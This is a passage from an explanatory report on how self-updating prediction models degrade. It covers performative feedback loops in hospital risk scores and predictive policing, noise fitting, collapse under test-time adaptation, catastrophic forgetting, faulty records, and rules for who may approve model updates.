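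Managers who saw only these figures would probably keep the crude model and blame the new method. Liley and colleagues recommend fitting both methods to the same recent data before deciding. If both do badly, the intervention is more likely to be the cause than the new method.

### A simulation in intensive care

In 2023 Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated the problem using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed a model's predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. When treatment saved a simulated patient, the patient's record still contained the signs that had predicted death, but the recorded outcome was survival.

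They set each model's alarm threshold so that it flagged 90% of the patients who died, then measured specificity, the share of survivors it left unflagged. The table shows the results for the three scenarios.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain a model of death once, after clinicians have used it | Lost 9% to 39% of specificity |
| Build a model of death after clinicians have used a model of acute kidney injury | Lost 8% to 15% of specificity |
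| Use both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If these losses are in percentage points, a single retraining added between 90 and 390 false alarms per 1,000 survivors. With that many extra alarms, a unit's staff would either waste much of their time responding or start ignoring the alarms.

The second scenario applies even to a hospital that has never retrained a model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so using a model that predicts one outcome changes the data for training a model to predict the other. In the third scenario, a clinician who acts on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition, which makes the other model's prediction out of date. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that fixing this would require collecting fresh data before each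 prediction, which can be costly or impractical. Vaid recommends that health systems record which patients' care a prediction has influenced.

The wide ranges come from the simulated levels of adherence and effectiveness, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. The study also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. So although it shows that the damage can be large, a hospital can't use it to predict the damage to its own model.

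### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory in which the distribution of the data depends on the model in use. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that results from its own use, so retraining on that data returns the same model, as at the 31% fixed point.

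They prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model, with the distance to it shrinking by a constant factor or faster each time, under three conditions:

- The loss, which measures prediction error, is strongly convex: it curves upward by at least an amount γ everywhere, so the data clearly favour one model.
- The loss is smooth: its gradient changes at a rate of at most β when the model or the data change.
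- People respond weakly to the model: changing its parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, and ε is less than γ/β.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For the squared error of a single score, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the first example ε is 0.6, which is why the scores settled.

A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one, because a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose chance of heads rises with the predicted chance. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 75% is stable because it makes the chance exactly 75%. A prediction of 83% is less well calibrated, since it raises the chance to only about 77%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 instead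 of 0.188) because the coin has become more predictable.

Neither kind of model is necessarily good for patients, because both definitions concern only how well predictions match what happens, while a hospital wants fewer readmissions. A score that caused every patient to be readmitted, and predicted this, would be both stable and perfectly accurate.

Thresholds are common, and they violate the condition of weak response. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin that give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off, so the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off. A single stable model may not exist in such cases, but they prove that a mixture of models can be stable however outcomes respond to predictions. To use a mixture, the school would pick one of the model's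 past versions at random for each prediction. The mixture is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower average error on the data that the mixture produced.

Any updating method creates such a mixture if it has vanishing regret relative to the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. Retraining on the whole history, instead of only the latest data, meets this condition if the loss is strongly convex.

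In the example with the 30% threshold, retraining on the whole history stops the large swings. The scores are 50%, 30%, 37%, 30%, 34%, and so on, getting closer to 30%. But staff still treat these patients only every second year, when the score is just above the threshold. In any given year either 10% or 50% of them have the event, so a score near 30% is never right. The average event rate is still 30%, as it was when the scores swung. A low-regret guarantee can therefore hold even when the updates don't benefit patients.

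### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the examples so far, acting on a high score made the event less likely. When acting on the prediction makes the event more likely, retraining reinforces the error instead of reversing it.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that helps decide who receives ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Doctors don't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. This patient and others like them don't receive ECMO, and they die. A model retrained on these deaths predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save many of them, but the data can't show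 this because none of them receive it.

The case is invented, but the mechanism requires only an effective treatment and a rule that withholds it from people predicted to do poorly. It is also harder to detect than the swings, because each version's predictions are consistent with the previous version's.

### Patrols that generate their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Officers record the crimes they discover there, and the software adds these records to its data. The patrols may have little effect on the amount of crime, but they strongly affect how much of it is recorded.

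*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn in which red balls stand for recorded crimes in district A and black balls for those in district B. Each day the police department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

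If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so the department never learns that the rates are equal. If an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the urn fills with black balls until almost every patrol goes to B.

The researchers then used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, for the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Those estimates would justify sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier district, but the simulated department ended up sending all of them there. Including crimes reported by residents reduces the problem, because people can report a crime wherever the officer is. If reports reflect true crime rates and count as much as crimes discovered by officers, the paper's formula gives the busier district about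 60% of patrols, which is close to 56.7%. But the researchers suspect that reports don't reflect true crime rates that well, since reporting also varies between areas.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to how often patrols visit. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department ignores 90% of the crimes officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Like the weighting of untreated patients, this method adjusts for the chance of observation. In simulation, it brought the allocation of patrols back in line with the true crime rates. When they applied it to a version of the commercial program PredPol, retrained daily on the previous 180 days of records, the predictions centered on the right level but remained noisy. The method may fail if officers don't discover crime at its true rate.

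The version of PredPol came from an earlier study of Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They found that it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac fed drug-crime data into PredPol's published algorithm and did not examine the company's actual predictions. PredPol replied that it doesn't predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*.

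That reply weakens the case against PredPol's product, but it doesn't affect the general argument, which applies to any crime that police are more likely to record when they are present. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations of Baltimore, where patrols were spread fairly evenly on the first day and much less evenly about a year later. All of this evidence comes from models and simulations, so the strength of the loop in a real police force remains uncertain.

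### Ways to correct the training data

The most direct remedy, which Chislett and colleagues recommend, is to retrain only on a holdout group, whose outcomes the score has not influenced. Several recent papers propose alternatives that don't withhold the score from anyone.

One approach is to predict a patient's risk separately for each treatment. In an example from *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, a 2026 paper on heart disease, a patient's predicted risk at a follow-up visit is 17.72% without statins and 13.28% if statins have improved the patient's risk factors as expected. A hospital can then compare the treated prediction with treated patients' outcomes and leave its estimate of untreated risk unchanged. The treated prediction depends on what the developers assume about the treatment. It fell to 12.42% when they allowed for statins also affecting risk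 in ways that the measured risk factors don't capture. Balcarcel and colleagues add that such models ideally need data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, the models rely on conditional exchangeability, like the monitoring methods described earlier.

A hospital that treats patients whose predicted risk is above a threshold can estimate the effect of treatment by comparing patients just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups have almost the same risk, but only the first receives treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this comparison to models and thresholds that change over time, and tests it in simulations of heart-disease prevention. The comparison gives little information about the effect on patients whose risks are far from any threshold the hospital has used, such as those at much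 higher risk.

A hospital can also use retraining to measure the strength of the feedback. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that three successive scores are enough if the response is linear, as in the first example, where the scores were 0.50, 0.20 and 0.38. The strength of the feedback is the second change in score divided by the first, or 0.18/(−0.30) = −0.6. The untreated risk is then 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.50, which is correct, and the hospital needs no holdout group to find it.

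The calculation fails if the world changes at the same time. Suppose better care lowers the untreated risk to 0.40 before the third version. The third score is then 0.28, and the calculation wrongly gives a feedback of −0.27 and an untreated risk of 0.33. A hospital couldn't detect either error from the three scores alone. Hospitals retrain because they suspect drift, so they will often need the method under conditions where it fails.

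Hardt also shows that adding a penalty that pulls every score towards zero can make retraining settle when feedback is strong. Suppose treatment lowers the risk by the full amount of the score, so that h(z) = 0.5 − z. Without the penalty, the scores alternate between 50% and 0%. With a penalty of 0.5, they settle at 20%. This score is miscalibrated, because 30% of the patients who receive it have the event. The hospital would still have to convert it back into an untreated risk.

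Hardt's results are somewhat reassuring about ranking. If each point of score lowers every patient's risk by the same amount, the settled scores are all too low by the same factor and patients keep their order. If treatment works better for some patients, the order can change. For example, a patient with an untreated risk of 50% whose risk falls by 0.6 points per point of score settles at a score of 31%, while a patient with an untreated risk of 40% whose risk falls by only 0.1 points settles at 36%. The first patient needs treatment more and benefits more from it, but now ranks lower.

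Another approach is to give the model its own earlier prediction as an input, so that it can learn how predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl found that this greatly improved accuracy in some simulations, but the benefit depended on the rule for choosing the final prediction. A rule that maximises accuracy can select the prediction most likely to come true, even if making that prediction leads to a bad outcome. They also used the same model with a rule that favoured a desired outcome instead.

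*Performative Risk Control* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the decision threshold in small steps that keep a chosen measure of harm within a limit. The method worked in a test on loan approvals where applicants changed their behaviour in response to the score. Its main drawback is that it sometimes finds no threshold better than the safe one it started with.

Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old score when a new one is introduced. Staff would act on the old score first, then use the new one to decide whether a patient needs anything more. This uses the new score correctly, because it estimates the risk that remains after the first round of treatment. But each version adds more interventions, at a total cost that may have no limit, and in some of their simulations the scores became chaotic. This part of their work did not go through peer review.

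### How far self-updating is to blame

These calculations are the same whoever approves a new version. A committee that retrains its model every January gets the same sequence of scores as software that retrains itself on the same schedule, and the retraining in Vaid's simulation could represent either. Locking the model prevents the loop only until someone notices that it predicts 50% where the hospital observes 20%, and recalibrates it.

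Self-updating makes the loop faster. With yearly updates, going from the first score to the fourth takes three years. It can take six months with software that releases a version, scores patients for a month and then waits 30 days for the last outcomes. A faster loop leaves less time to discover the problem before many patients have received misleading scores.

Frequent small updates can also remove the clearest warning sign, a large swing in the scores. When a yearly update cuts a group's score from 50% to 20%, and the next one nearly doubles it, somebody will probably ask why. Suppose software instead moves each score a tenth of the way towards the latest outcomes. Ignoring the delay in outcomes, the score falls from 50% to 47%, reaches 39% after five updates and 35% after ten, and approaches 31% without ever rising. These patients would seem to be getting gradually healthier, although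 the share who have the event rises from 20% towards 31%. A frozen copy of the original model would still give them 50%, so staff could see the two models' scores diverge. But the scores would also diverge if the untreated risk had really fallen, and in this example the recorded outcomes end up matching the updated model's scores either way.

Human review has an advantage over self-updating only if the reviewers look at more than accuracy. A doctor who reviews the retrained model's weights may notice that a drug known to be dangerous now appears safe. A committee that checks only calibration will approve every version in the table, because each one matches the outcomes from just before its release. Liley and colleagues warn that without a holdout group, the people managing the model may not recognise that its performance is getting worse.

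Software that retrains only on a holdout group avoids the feedback loop even if nobody approves its updates, so the choice of training data matters more here than who approves the updates. However, the software would have to update much less often. If the invented hospital withholds the score from 5% of its patients, it collects about 19 usable outcomes a week, including two or three returns, which is far too few to justify a weekly update.

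## Other ways self-updating makes predictions worse

Retraining on a holdout group removes the feedback loop, but a self-updating model can get worse even if nobody acts on its predictions. It can fit chance variation, train on its own predictions as if they were observed outcomes, lose what it learned from older cases, or learn from faulty records.

### Fitting noise

Updating a model when risks haven't changed can build chance variation into its predictions, as the comparison of update schedules showed. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* weighs this harm against the benefit of updating when risks do change. The researchers fitted a model to 10,000 simulated people, whose risk depended on their age, a biomarker, a second illness and a treatment. New data then arrived every quarter. They compared leaving the model alone, recalibrating it, refitting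 all its weights to that quarter's data, and making a Bayesian update that combined old and new estimates. They ran each scenario 600 times.

Every updating method worsened calibration when the event rate stayed constant, at 5% a year in the simulation. In one version, 1,000 new patients joined each month and follow-up stopped at the end of the quarter, which gives about 25 events per quarter. Such a count will be off by 5 or more about a third of the time through chance alone. Recalibration would then raise or lower everyone's predicted risk by at least a fifth, even though the true risk hadn't changed.

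Updating helped a lot when risks did change. In another scenario, more and more patients received a new treatment. The unchanged model's calibration intercept fell to between −0.58 and −1.18, so the model predicted about 1.8 to 3.3 times as many events as occurred. Quarterly recalibration reduced this to about 1.3 to 1.4 times. Quarterly refitting and Bayesian updating removed almost all the error, because they could estimate the treatment's effect.

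Refitting isn't always possible, though. When the treatment also went to people with an uncommon illness, the software could refit only 5% of the simulated models at the first attempt and 32% at the third, because too few patients had both the illness and the treatment. When refitting failed, the researchers kept the previous version. Without such a rule, a self-updating system may stop working or release a model with meaningless weights.

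Software can also update a model to fit a change that turns out to be temporary. The researchers used the same methods to predict, from the records of one million British adults, who would catch COVID-19 and die of it. They recalibrated a model on data from August to October 2020, when few people were dying, and tested it on the following winter's wave. Its intercept was 3.16, so about 24 times as many people died as it predicted. The original model, fitted to the first wave and never updated, was off by a factor of only 1.8. The refitted and Bayesian models were almost exactly right that winter, probably because they also used local infection rates. But in the next three months, the original model was the best calibrated.

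A weight that rises at one update and falls at the next is a sign that the model is fitting noise. Refitting produced more of these reversals than Bayesian updating, which limits how far one quarter's data can change the model. That limit also slows the model's response to real change. One Bayesian update on a million records took 12 to 24 hours, and the first Bayesian update worsened the model's ranking of patients, with a c-statistic of 0.76 compared with 0.92 for the unchanged model. The original model allowed the underlying risk to vary over time, but the Bayesian software treated it as constant, so the old weights were a poor starting point.

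### Learning from its own guesses

Some software updates a model without waiting for outcomes. In self-training, it treats some of the model's predictions as true outcomes and retrains the model on them. In test-time adaptation, it adjusts a deployed model to each new batch of inputs, often by making the model more confident in its current predictions.

Self-training can work when cases fall into distinct groups. If a model recognises a few clear pictures of ships, it can label similar pictures with some confidence, which then help it recognise slightly less similar ones. Doak, Smith and Ingram (2020), in *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation*, tested self-training on 4,000 satellite images, a quarter of which showed ships. When people had labelled only 5% to 10% of the images, self-training improved performance by about 10%. The gain disappeared as the share of labelled images grew.

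The result depends heavily on the first labels. In another test, Doak and colleagues used artificial data with two crescent-shaped groups of points and gave the software correct labels for 20 of them. Self-training on a stream of new points raised accuracy by about 2%. With a different choice of 20 points, which left parts of the crescents without labels, performance was about 15% lower because the software mislabelled the points there and then learned from its own labels. Neither test included a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

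A risk score is much less suited to self-training than a ship detector. If 10 of every 1,000 patients at the invented hospital score above 50%, software that records the more likely outcome for each patient will record 10 returns, although about 120 patients will come back. A flexible model retrained on these labels will give the 10 patients a risk near 100% and everyone else a risk near zero. The hospital could instead use each score as a partial outcome, so that a patient with a score of 10% counts as a tenth of a return. Retraining then reproduces the same model, because the scores contain no new information about who comes back.

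#### Collapse under long adaptation

Most research on test-time adaptation is in image recognition, where an adapting model can deteriorate gradually and then fail completely. Suppose fog makes a model mistake a dog for a wolf, with 60% confidence. Adaptation raises this confidence, and the same adjustment makes the model more likely to label other animals in fog as wolves. Adapting to those wrong labels strengthens the tendency further. Eventually the model assigns almost every picture to a few categories, which researchers call model collapse.

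Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, measured this on long streams of artificially distorted photographs from about 1,000 categories, with each distortion gradually fading into the next. The table shows the share of photographs that a model classified correctly. ETA (2022) and REM (2025) are adaptation methods with no safeguard against collapse.

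| Adaptation | Easy stream | Medium stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| ETA | 45.1% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| ETA, reset at fixed intervals | 60.0% | 50.5% | 23.3% |
| ETA, reset when collapse seems near | 60.6% | 51.6% | 24.5% |
| REM | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

Without resets, ETA was worse than no adaptation on every stream. Adaptation methods have improved, and REM added 11 percentage points of accuracy on the easy stream and 16 on the medium one. But on the hard stream, REM was less accurate on average than the unadapted model, and its results varied widely. An organisation without true outcomes would have trouble telling which kind of stream it had.

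Resetting replaces the adapted parameters with the original ones, which erases accumulated errors. Resetting on a fixed schedule, such as every 1,000 batches, is enough to prevent the worst failures. But each reset also erases everything useful the model has learned, so accuracy drops and takes time to recover. Lim and colleagues tested this by repeating the same four distortions 20 times. A model with fixed resets got 35.6% right the first time and 35.8% the last time, so it retained almost nothing it had learned. With their selective resets, the same model improved from 35.7% to 43.0%. Even fixed resets were far better than no adaptation, which left the model with only 3.1% right.

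Their method decides when to reset by measuring how concentrated the predictions are. For each batch, it averages the model's outputs, converts the average into a probability p for each category, and calculates

C = Σ p ln(p)

With 1,000 categories, C is about −6.9 if the predictions are spread evenly and 0 if all of them fall into one category. When C exceeds its moving average, the software resets layers of the model, starting with those closest to the output, because errors from wrong labels tend to start there. The further C is above the average, the more layers the software resets.

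This gives operators a way to detect collapse without knowing outcomes. On a hard stream, the correlation between C and accuracy was 0.88 in absolute value. Using average confidence instead would be dangerous, because adaptation also raises the model's confidence in its wrong answers. A hospital that estimated accuracy from confidence could see the estimate rise while the model collapsed.

Concentrated predictions can also have a harmless cause, such as a batch that really contains mostly one category. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that software can't tell harmless concentration from harmful concentration without true labels, but they found that unnecessary resets did little harm and often helped. That finding applies to photographs from roughly balanced categories, or to streams where the moving average can track the imbalance. It also depends on the original model still being worth returning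 to, because a reset restores an outdated model if the correct answers have changed since its training.

### Forgetting older and rarer cases

A model can lose old knowledge even when it learns from true outcomes. Suppose that strong vibration means a worn tool when a machine makes product A, but is normal when it makes product B. If the factory switches to B for several months and the software updates the model only on the latest data, the weight for vibration falls towards zero. When the factory makes A again, the model misses the worn tools. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) explain in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* that it happens because the same parameters store what the model learned about both products.

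Bosch, the German engineering company, has this problem in its factories. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. New configurations kept entering production while older ones remained in use, and the machines produced too much sensor data to store in full and retrain on repeatedly. The study compared continual learning, which is designed to learn from new data without losing old knowledge, with ordinary fine-tuning, online learning, domain adaptation and a separate model for each configuration.

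Continual learning predicted better than these alternatives and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%. Some of that gain may have come from better predictions for new configurations, so it doesn't measure the effect of forgetting alone. A model trained on only one configuration can't forget it when another arrives, but separate models still did worse, presumably because each one learned from less data.

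The methods that reduce forgetting all have a cost:

- Replay mixes stored old cases into each update. It needs storage, and privacy rules may forbid keeping the cases.
- Penalties on change protect the parameters that mattered most for old cases. They also slow down learning from new ones.
- Frozen modules keep the old parts of a network unchanged and add new parts for new tasks. The network keeps growing, and the software usually has to know which task each case belongs to.
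- Reconstruction, which Janetzky and colleagues propose, recovers approximate old training cases from the model's own parameters and mixes them into the update.

*Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) later tested reconstruction on data from a precision-machining process at Bosch and reports large gains there too. With this method, a factory can store a model instead of its old sensor readings. For a hospital, this would be alarming, because deleting records doesn't protect patients if someone can recover those records from the model.

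*Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) compares methods for finding defects in photographs of manufactured products. Replay and freezing both limited forgetting, with forgetting scores of 0.023 for a method that replayed stored examples and zero for one with a frozen network. Another method improved on its earlier tasks but detected defects hardly better than chance. A model that learns nothing also scores low on forgetting, so a low score is not a sufficient reason to choose a method.

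Forgetting also affects language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as processing business documents. *ESCROW* (2026) describes software that repeatedly revises an agent based on feedback from its use. Over four rounds of 210 cases each, the agent's success rate on older cases fell from about 86% to 70%, because later revisions brought back mistakes that earlier ones had fixed. When the software kept the solved cases and checked each revision against them, the rate stayed near 84%. The agent learned the new cases about equally well either way, so the main drawback was having to store and rerun the old ones.

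At the invented hospital, an updater that discounts old outcomes too quickly could lose what it learned from the previous winter. With weekly updates and a forgetting factor of 0.90, outcomes from 40 weeks ago have only about 1.5% of the weight of the latest ones. If winter patients return for different reasons from summer patients, the model has to relearn the winter pattern every year from patients it scores wrongly in the meantime. A factor of 0.99 keeps about two-thirds of the weight after 40 weeks, but the model then adapts much more slowly to lasting changes.

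#### Losses that an average hides

The obvious sign of forgetting is a fall in accuracy on old cases, but people can detect it only if they keep old cases and test every new version on them. Even then, comparing only overall accuracy can hide new failures, because improvements on other cases offset them. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tests updates to software that plans a car's route through simulated traffic. Among the scenarios an update wasn't meant to affect, 26% to 29% switched between success and failure, but the overall success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points.

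If the outcomes of 28 of 100 scenarios change and the success rate falls by 6 points, 17 scenarios have gone from success to failure and 11 from failure to success. The 11 new successes don't help a passenger who depends on one of the 17 scenarios that now fail. The equivalent in a hospital would be an update that keeps the same AUC but moves many patients across the nurse's threshold.

The usual measure of forgetting can miss a decline that happens while a model is learning a task, because it compares the model's final performance on that task with its performance just after learning it. Across 12 runs, the driving software's simulated-driving score changed by only −0.007 on this measure. But learning had already lowered the score by 0.130 compared with the original model, so the final versions were clearly worse than the original. Only a comparison with a frozen reference showed this.

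### Learning from faulty records

Self-updating can work as intended and still make predictions worse if the recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose the invented hospital's emergency department changes its computer system, and a third of all returns no longer reach the updating software. The recorded return rate falls from 12% to 8%. The software lowers the scores by about a third, which makes them fit the recorded outcomes perfectly. But a patient with a true risk of 27% now gets a score of 18%, and the nurse doesn't call.

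Inputs can also be faulty, for example when a laboratory changes its units or a sensor gets stuck at one value. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, distinguish such corruption from real drift because the observed inputs change but the relation the model should learn does not. Adapting to the fault is therefore a mistake, yet an alarm that monitors only the error rate may not distinguish corruption from drift. A locked model also gives wrong predictions while a sensor is broken, but its predictions recover once the sensor is repaired, whereas a model that has adapted to the broken sensor starts giving wrong predictions after the repair.

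People who can influence the records that train a model may also falsify them if they would benefit from different predictions. With a locked model, a false record affects at most the case it concerns, but with a self-updating model it can affect every later prediction. The risk is greatest where outsiders, such as users of a commercial product, supply the feedback and the model learns from it before anyone checks it. An organisation can limit how much any one source contributes to an update, but this also slows learning when one source is the first to record a real change.

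#### Staged trials and rollback

Besides starting suddenly, a fault may leave missing values or impossible readings, which software can detect before any outcome arrives. Sadeghian and colleagues built a system that makes such checks and retrains only when an alarm has gone off, enough outcomes are available, and the current model has measurably got worse. Each new version must pass a two-stage trial on live cases before full release. If it fails, or if the inputs look corrupted, the system returns to the previous version and suspends retraining for a while.

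They compared this system with six simpler policies on 13 streams of data, five of which they had altered to include known changes or faults. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. They had predicted that the cautious system would never do meaningfully worse than the simpler policies, but it did. When retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, removing the trial, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. On the stream designed to test corrupted inputs, the system rolled back, but policies that simply retrained scored higher.

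A likely reason is that trials and suspensions, like the filter that Han and colleagues tested, delay good updates as well as bad ones, while a frequently retrained model can recover from bad updates once clean data return. Before any real drift began, the cautious system did retrain less often, at between an eighth and a third of the rate of a policy that retrained after every alarm. On four streams, it also beat retraining after alarms, periodic retraining and no response, but only within a limited range of higher retraining costs on each.

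These scores count every wrong prediction equally. That is reasonable for a website that recommends articles, where plain retraining may well be the better policy. A hospital might accept many slightly outdated risk scores to avoid one update that makes the model miss a hundred high-risk patients, and would then value the trial more. Its trial would also have to last at least 30 days for the outcomes to be known.

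Restoring the previous version of the model doesn't remove the faulty records, so the next update can reintroduce the same fault. The hospital has to correct or exclude those records before updating again. With Bayesian updating, it also needs a dated copy of every past estimate, because each new estimate mixes good and bad evidence that nobody can separate afterwards.

### What a reviewer would notice

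None of these experiments included human reviewers, but they indicate what a reviewer would have to look at. Collapse is easy to recognise because nearly all the predictions fall in a few categories. But test-time adaptation changes the model after every batch, so a committee that meets quarterly would find a collapsed model long after people had begun using its predictions. An automatic check for predictions concentrating in a few categories is more useful here than a committee.

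Fitted noise is harder to see in a single update than across several. If the weight for diabetes rises by a fifth, a doctor can probably think of a reason why diabetes has become more dangerous. A reviewer who sees the last eight versions side by side, with the uncertainty of each weight, is more likely to notice that the weight rises and falls without a pattern. For the COVID-19 model, the most useful thing to know was that a quiet summer would not last, and many doctors could have said so. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* warns against automating updates too far because clinicians may notice a change before it shows in the data.

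Reviewers will usually miss forgetting if the report contains only averages. A committee that saw the driving software's success rate fall by 0.6 points would probably approve the update without learning that more than a quarter of the results had changed. Reviewers need a list of the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, including cases from groups that are rare in recent data.

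Faulty outcomes can pass even a careful statistical review. When the emergency department's system loses a third of the returns, the outcomes that the hospital holds back for testing have the same fault. The updated model predicts 8%, the test data show 8%, and the frozen reference still predicts 12%, as if care had improved. A reviewer would have good reason to approve the update unless they knew about the new computer system and asked whether it had lost any records. Slow, deliberate falsification would be even harder to notice. Comparing a sample of the recorded outcomes with an independent source, such as insurance claims or telephone calls to patients, could expose either problem.

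## Deciding who may approve an update

Reviewers and software miss different faults, so an organisation can divide updates between them. It can let software make the changes that would do little harm if they were wrong, and leave the rest to people.

### Between full approval and full autonomy

One such arrangement is for people to decide in advance how far software may change a model, and to let the software make updates within those bounds without further approval. The bounds need to limit both the size of each update and the total change since a person last approved a version, because small updates can add up. For example, if the software adds 0.1 to every patient's log-odds each month, one update raises a score of 10% to 10.9%, but twelve raise it to 27%.

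A parallel trial tests a new version before anyone relies on it. Both versions score the same patients, staff see only the current version's scores, and the hospital compares the two when the outcomes arrive. The invented hospital discharges about 1,650 patients a month. If every patient's log-odds have risen by 0.38, the corrected version would perform better in about 99 of 100 one-month trials. If they have risen by only 0.1, it would perform better in about three of four. Small corrections are therefore hard to test but do little harm, so bounds suit them better. Trials suit large corrections, which are easier to test and can do a lot of harm.

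A parallel trial can't show how staff will respond to the new scores, because staff don't see those scores during the trial. The hospital can find out by releasing the new version on a few wards first. If the new version sends the nurse more patients than she can call, only those wards are affected.

With automatic rollback, software restores the previous version when a preset condition occurs. This limits how long a bad update stays in use, but it can also undo a good one. Sadeghian and colleagues had mixed results with rollback, so it makes most sense where a bad update does much more harm than a late one.

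### A rule set for the invented hospital

The rules below are an illustration, not a standard. They assume that the nurse calls everyone who scores 20% or higher, except in a holdout group of 5% of patients. Shifts are in log-odds.

| Change | Who may make it | Conditions | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept by up to 0.1 a quarter, and up to 0.2 since a person last approved a version | Software | Automatic data checks find no fault, and no alarm is under investigation | The medical director, who set the limits |
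| Shift the intercept further, or change the slope | The doctor in charge of the model | An analyst has confirmed the error and looked for its cause | That doctor |
| Change the weights, the predictors or the definition of a return | The model committee | A parallel trial, and a list of the patients who would cross the threshold | The committee's chair |
| Change the nurse's threshold | The head of nursing, with the doctor in charge | Enough staff for the calls | The head of nursing |
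| Change these limits, the alarm or the rollback rules | The medical director | A test on past records, including faulty ones | The medical director |

The software fits the intercept only to patients who scored below 20%, because the nurse called none of them and so didn't alter their outcomes. It also sets aside a fifth of these patients for monitoring. That leaves about 3,400 a quarter, which gives the intercept a standard error of about 0.06. If nothing has changed, chance would still push the estimate past the limit of 0.1 about one time in ten, and the doctor would investigate unnecessarily. The software has to assume that high scorers' risk has shifted by the same amount as low scorers' risk. The holdout group contains only about 150 high scorers a year, so an analyst can check that assumption roughly once a year.

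Two conditions trigger a rollback:

- In the first week, the new version puts at least a third more or a third fewer patients above 20% than the old version does among the same patients. A permitted shift of 0.1 should add only about 20 patients per 1,000 to the usual 150, so a larger difference suggests a programming error.
- Once a month's outcomes are complete, the old version is clearly better calibrated than the new one on the same patients.

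After a rollback, the software makes no more updates until the analyst has found out why it was needed. Missing inputs or a sudden drop in recorded returns also suspend updating, but they don't trigger a rollback, because the old version would receive the same faulty data.

These rules would have limited the damage in some of the earlier examples. When the emergency department's new computer system lost a third of all returns, unrestricted software cut one patient's score from 27% to 18%. Even if the data checks had missed the fault, the limit would have kept this patient's score at about 25%, so the nurse would still have called. The doctor would also have received a request to lower everyone's log-odds by 0.45, which is large enough to prompt questions. In another example, feedback slowly pulled a score down from 50% to 31%. The limit on total change would have held it at 45% until somebody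 had looked for the reason.

Bounds also delay good corrections. In the bad winter, the right shift was 0.38, and the software could make only about a quarter of it. Until a person approved the rest, the nurse would miss most of the patients whose risk had passed 20%. The hospital should therefore require the doctor to decide within a few days, and should name a deputy for holidays.

Someone has to be responsible for the automatic changes too. Otherwise, the analyst can blame the software and the doctor can say they never saw the update. If the medical director is responsible, they have a reason to set the limits carefully.

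### Approval rules written as software

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) turned approval rules into a program and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis. After each retraining, the program tests the new version on a fixed set of 4,067 patients and makes one of four decisions: approve, approve with conditions, send to clinical review, or reject. A separate alarm indicates whether the version already in use is at risk. The table shows five of the eleven rounds.

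| Round | What the researchers did | Sepsis cases detected (sensitivity) | Decision on the new version | Alarm for the version in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trained the original model | 72.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Added patients from another hospital | 80.9% | Approve with conditions | No |
| 7 | Contaminated the training data with another hospital's records | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
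| 8 | Added 100 patients with extremely distorted inputs | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 10 | Added 25,000 records with corrupted inputs and outcomes | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

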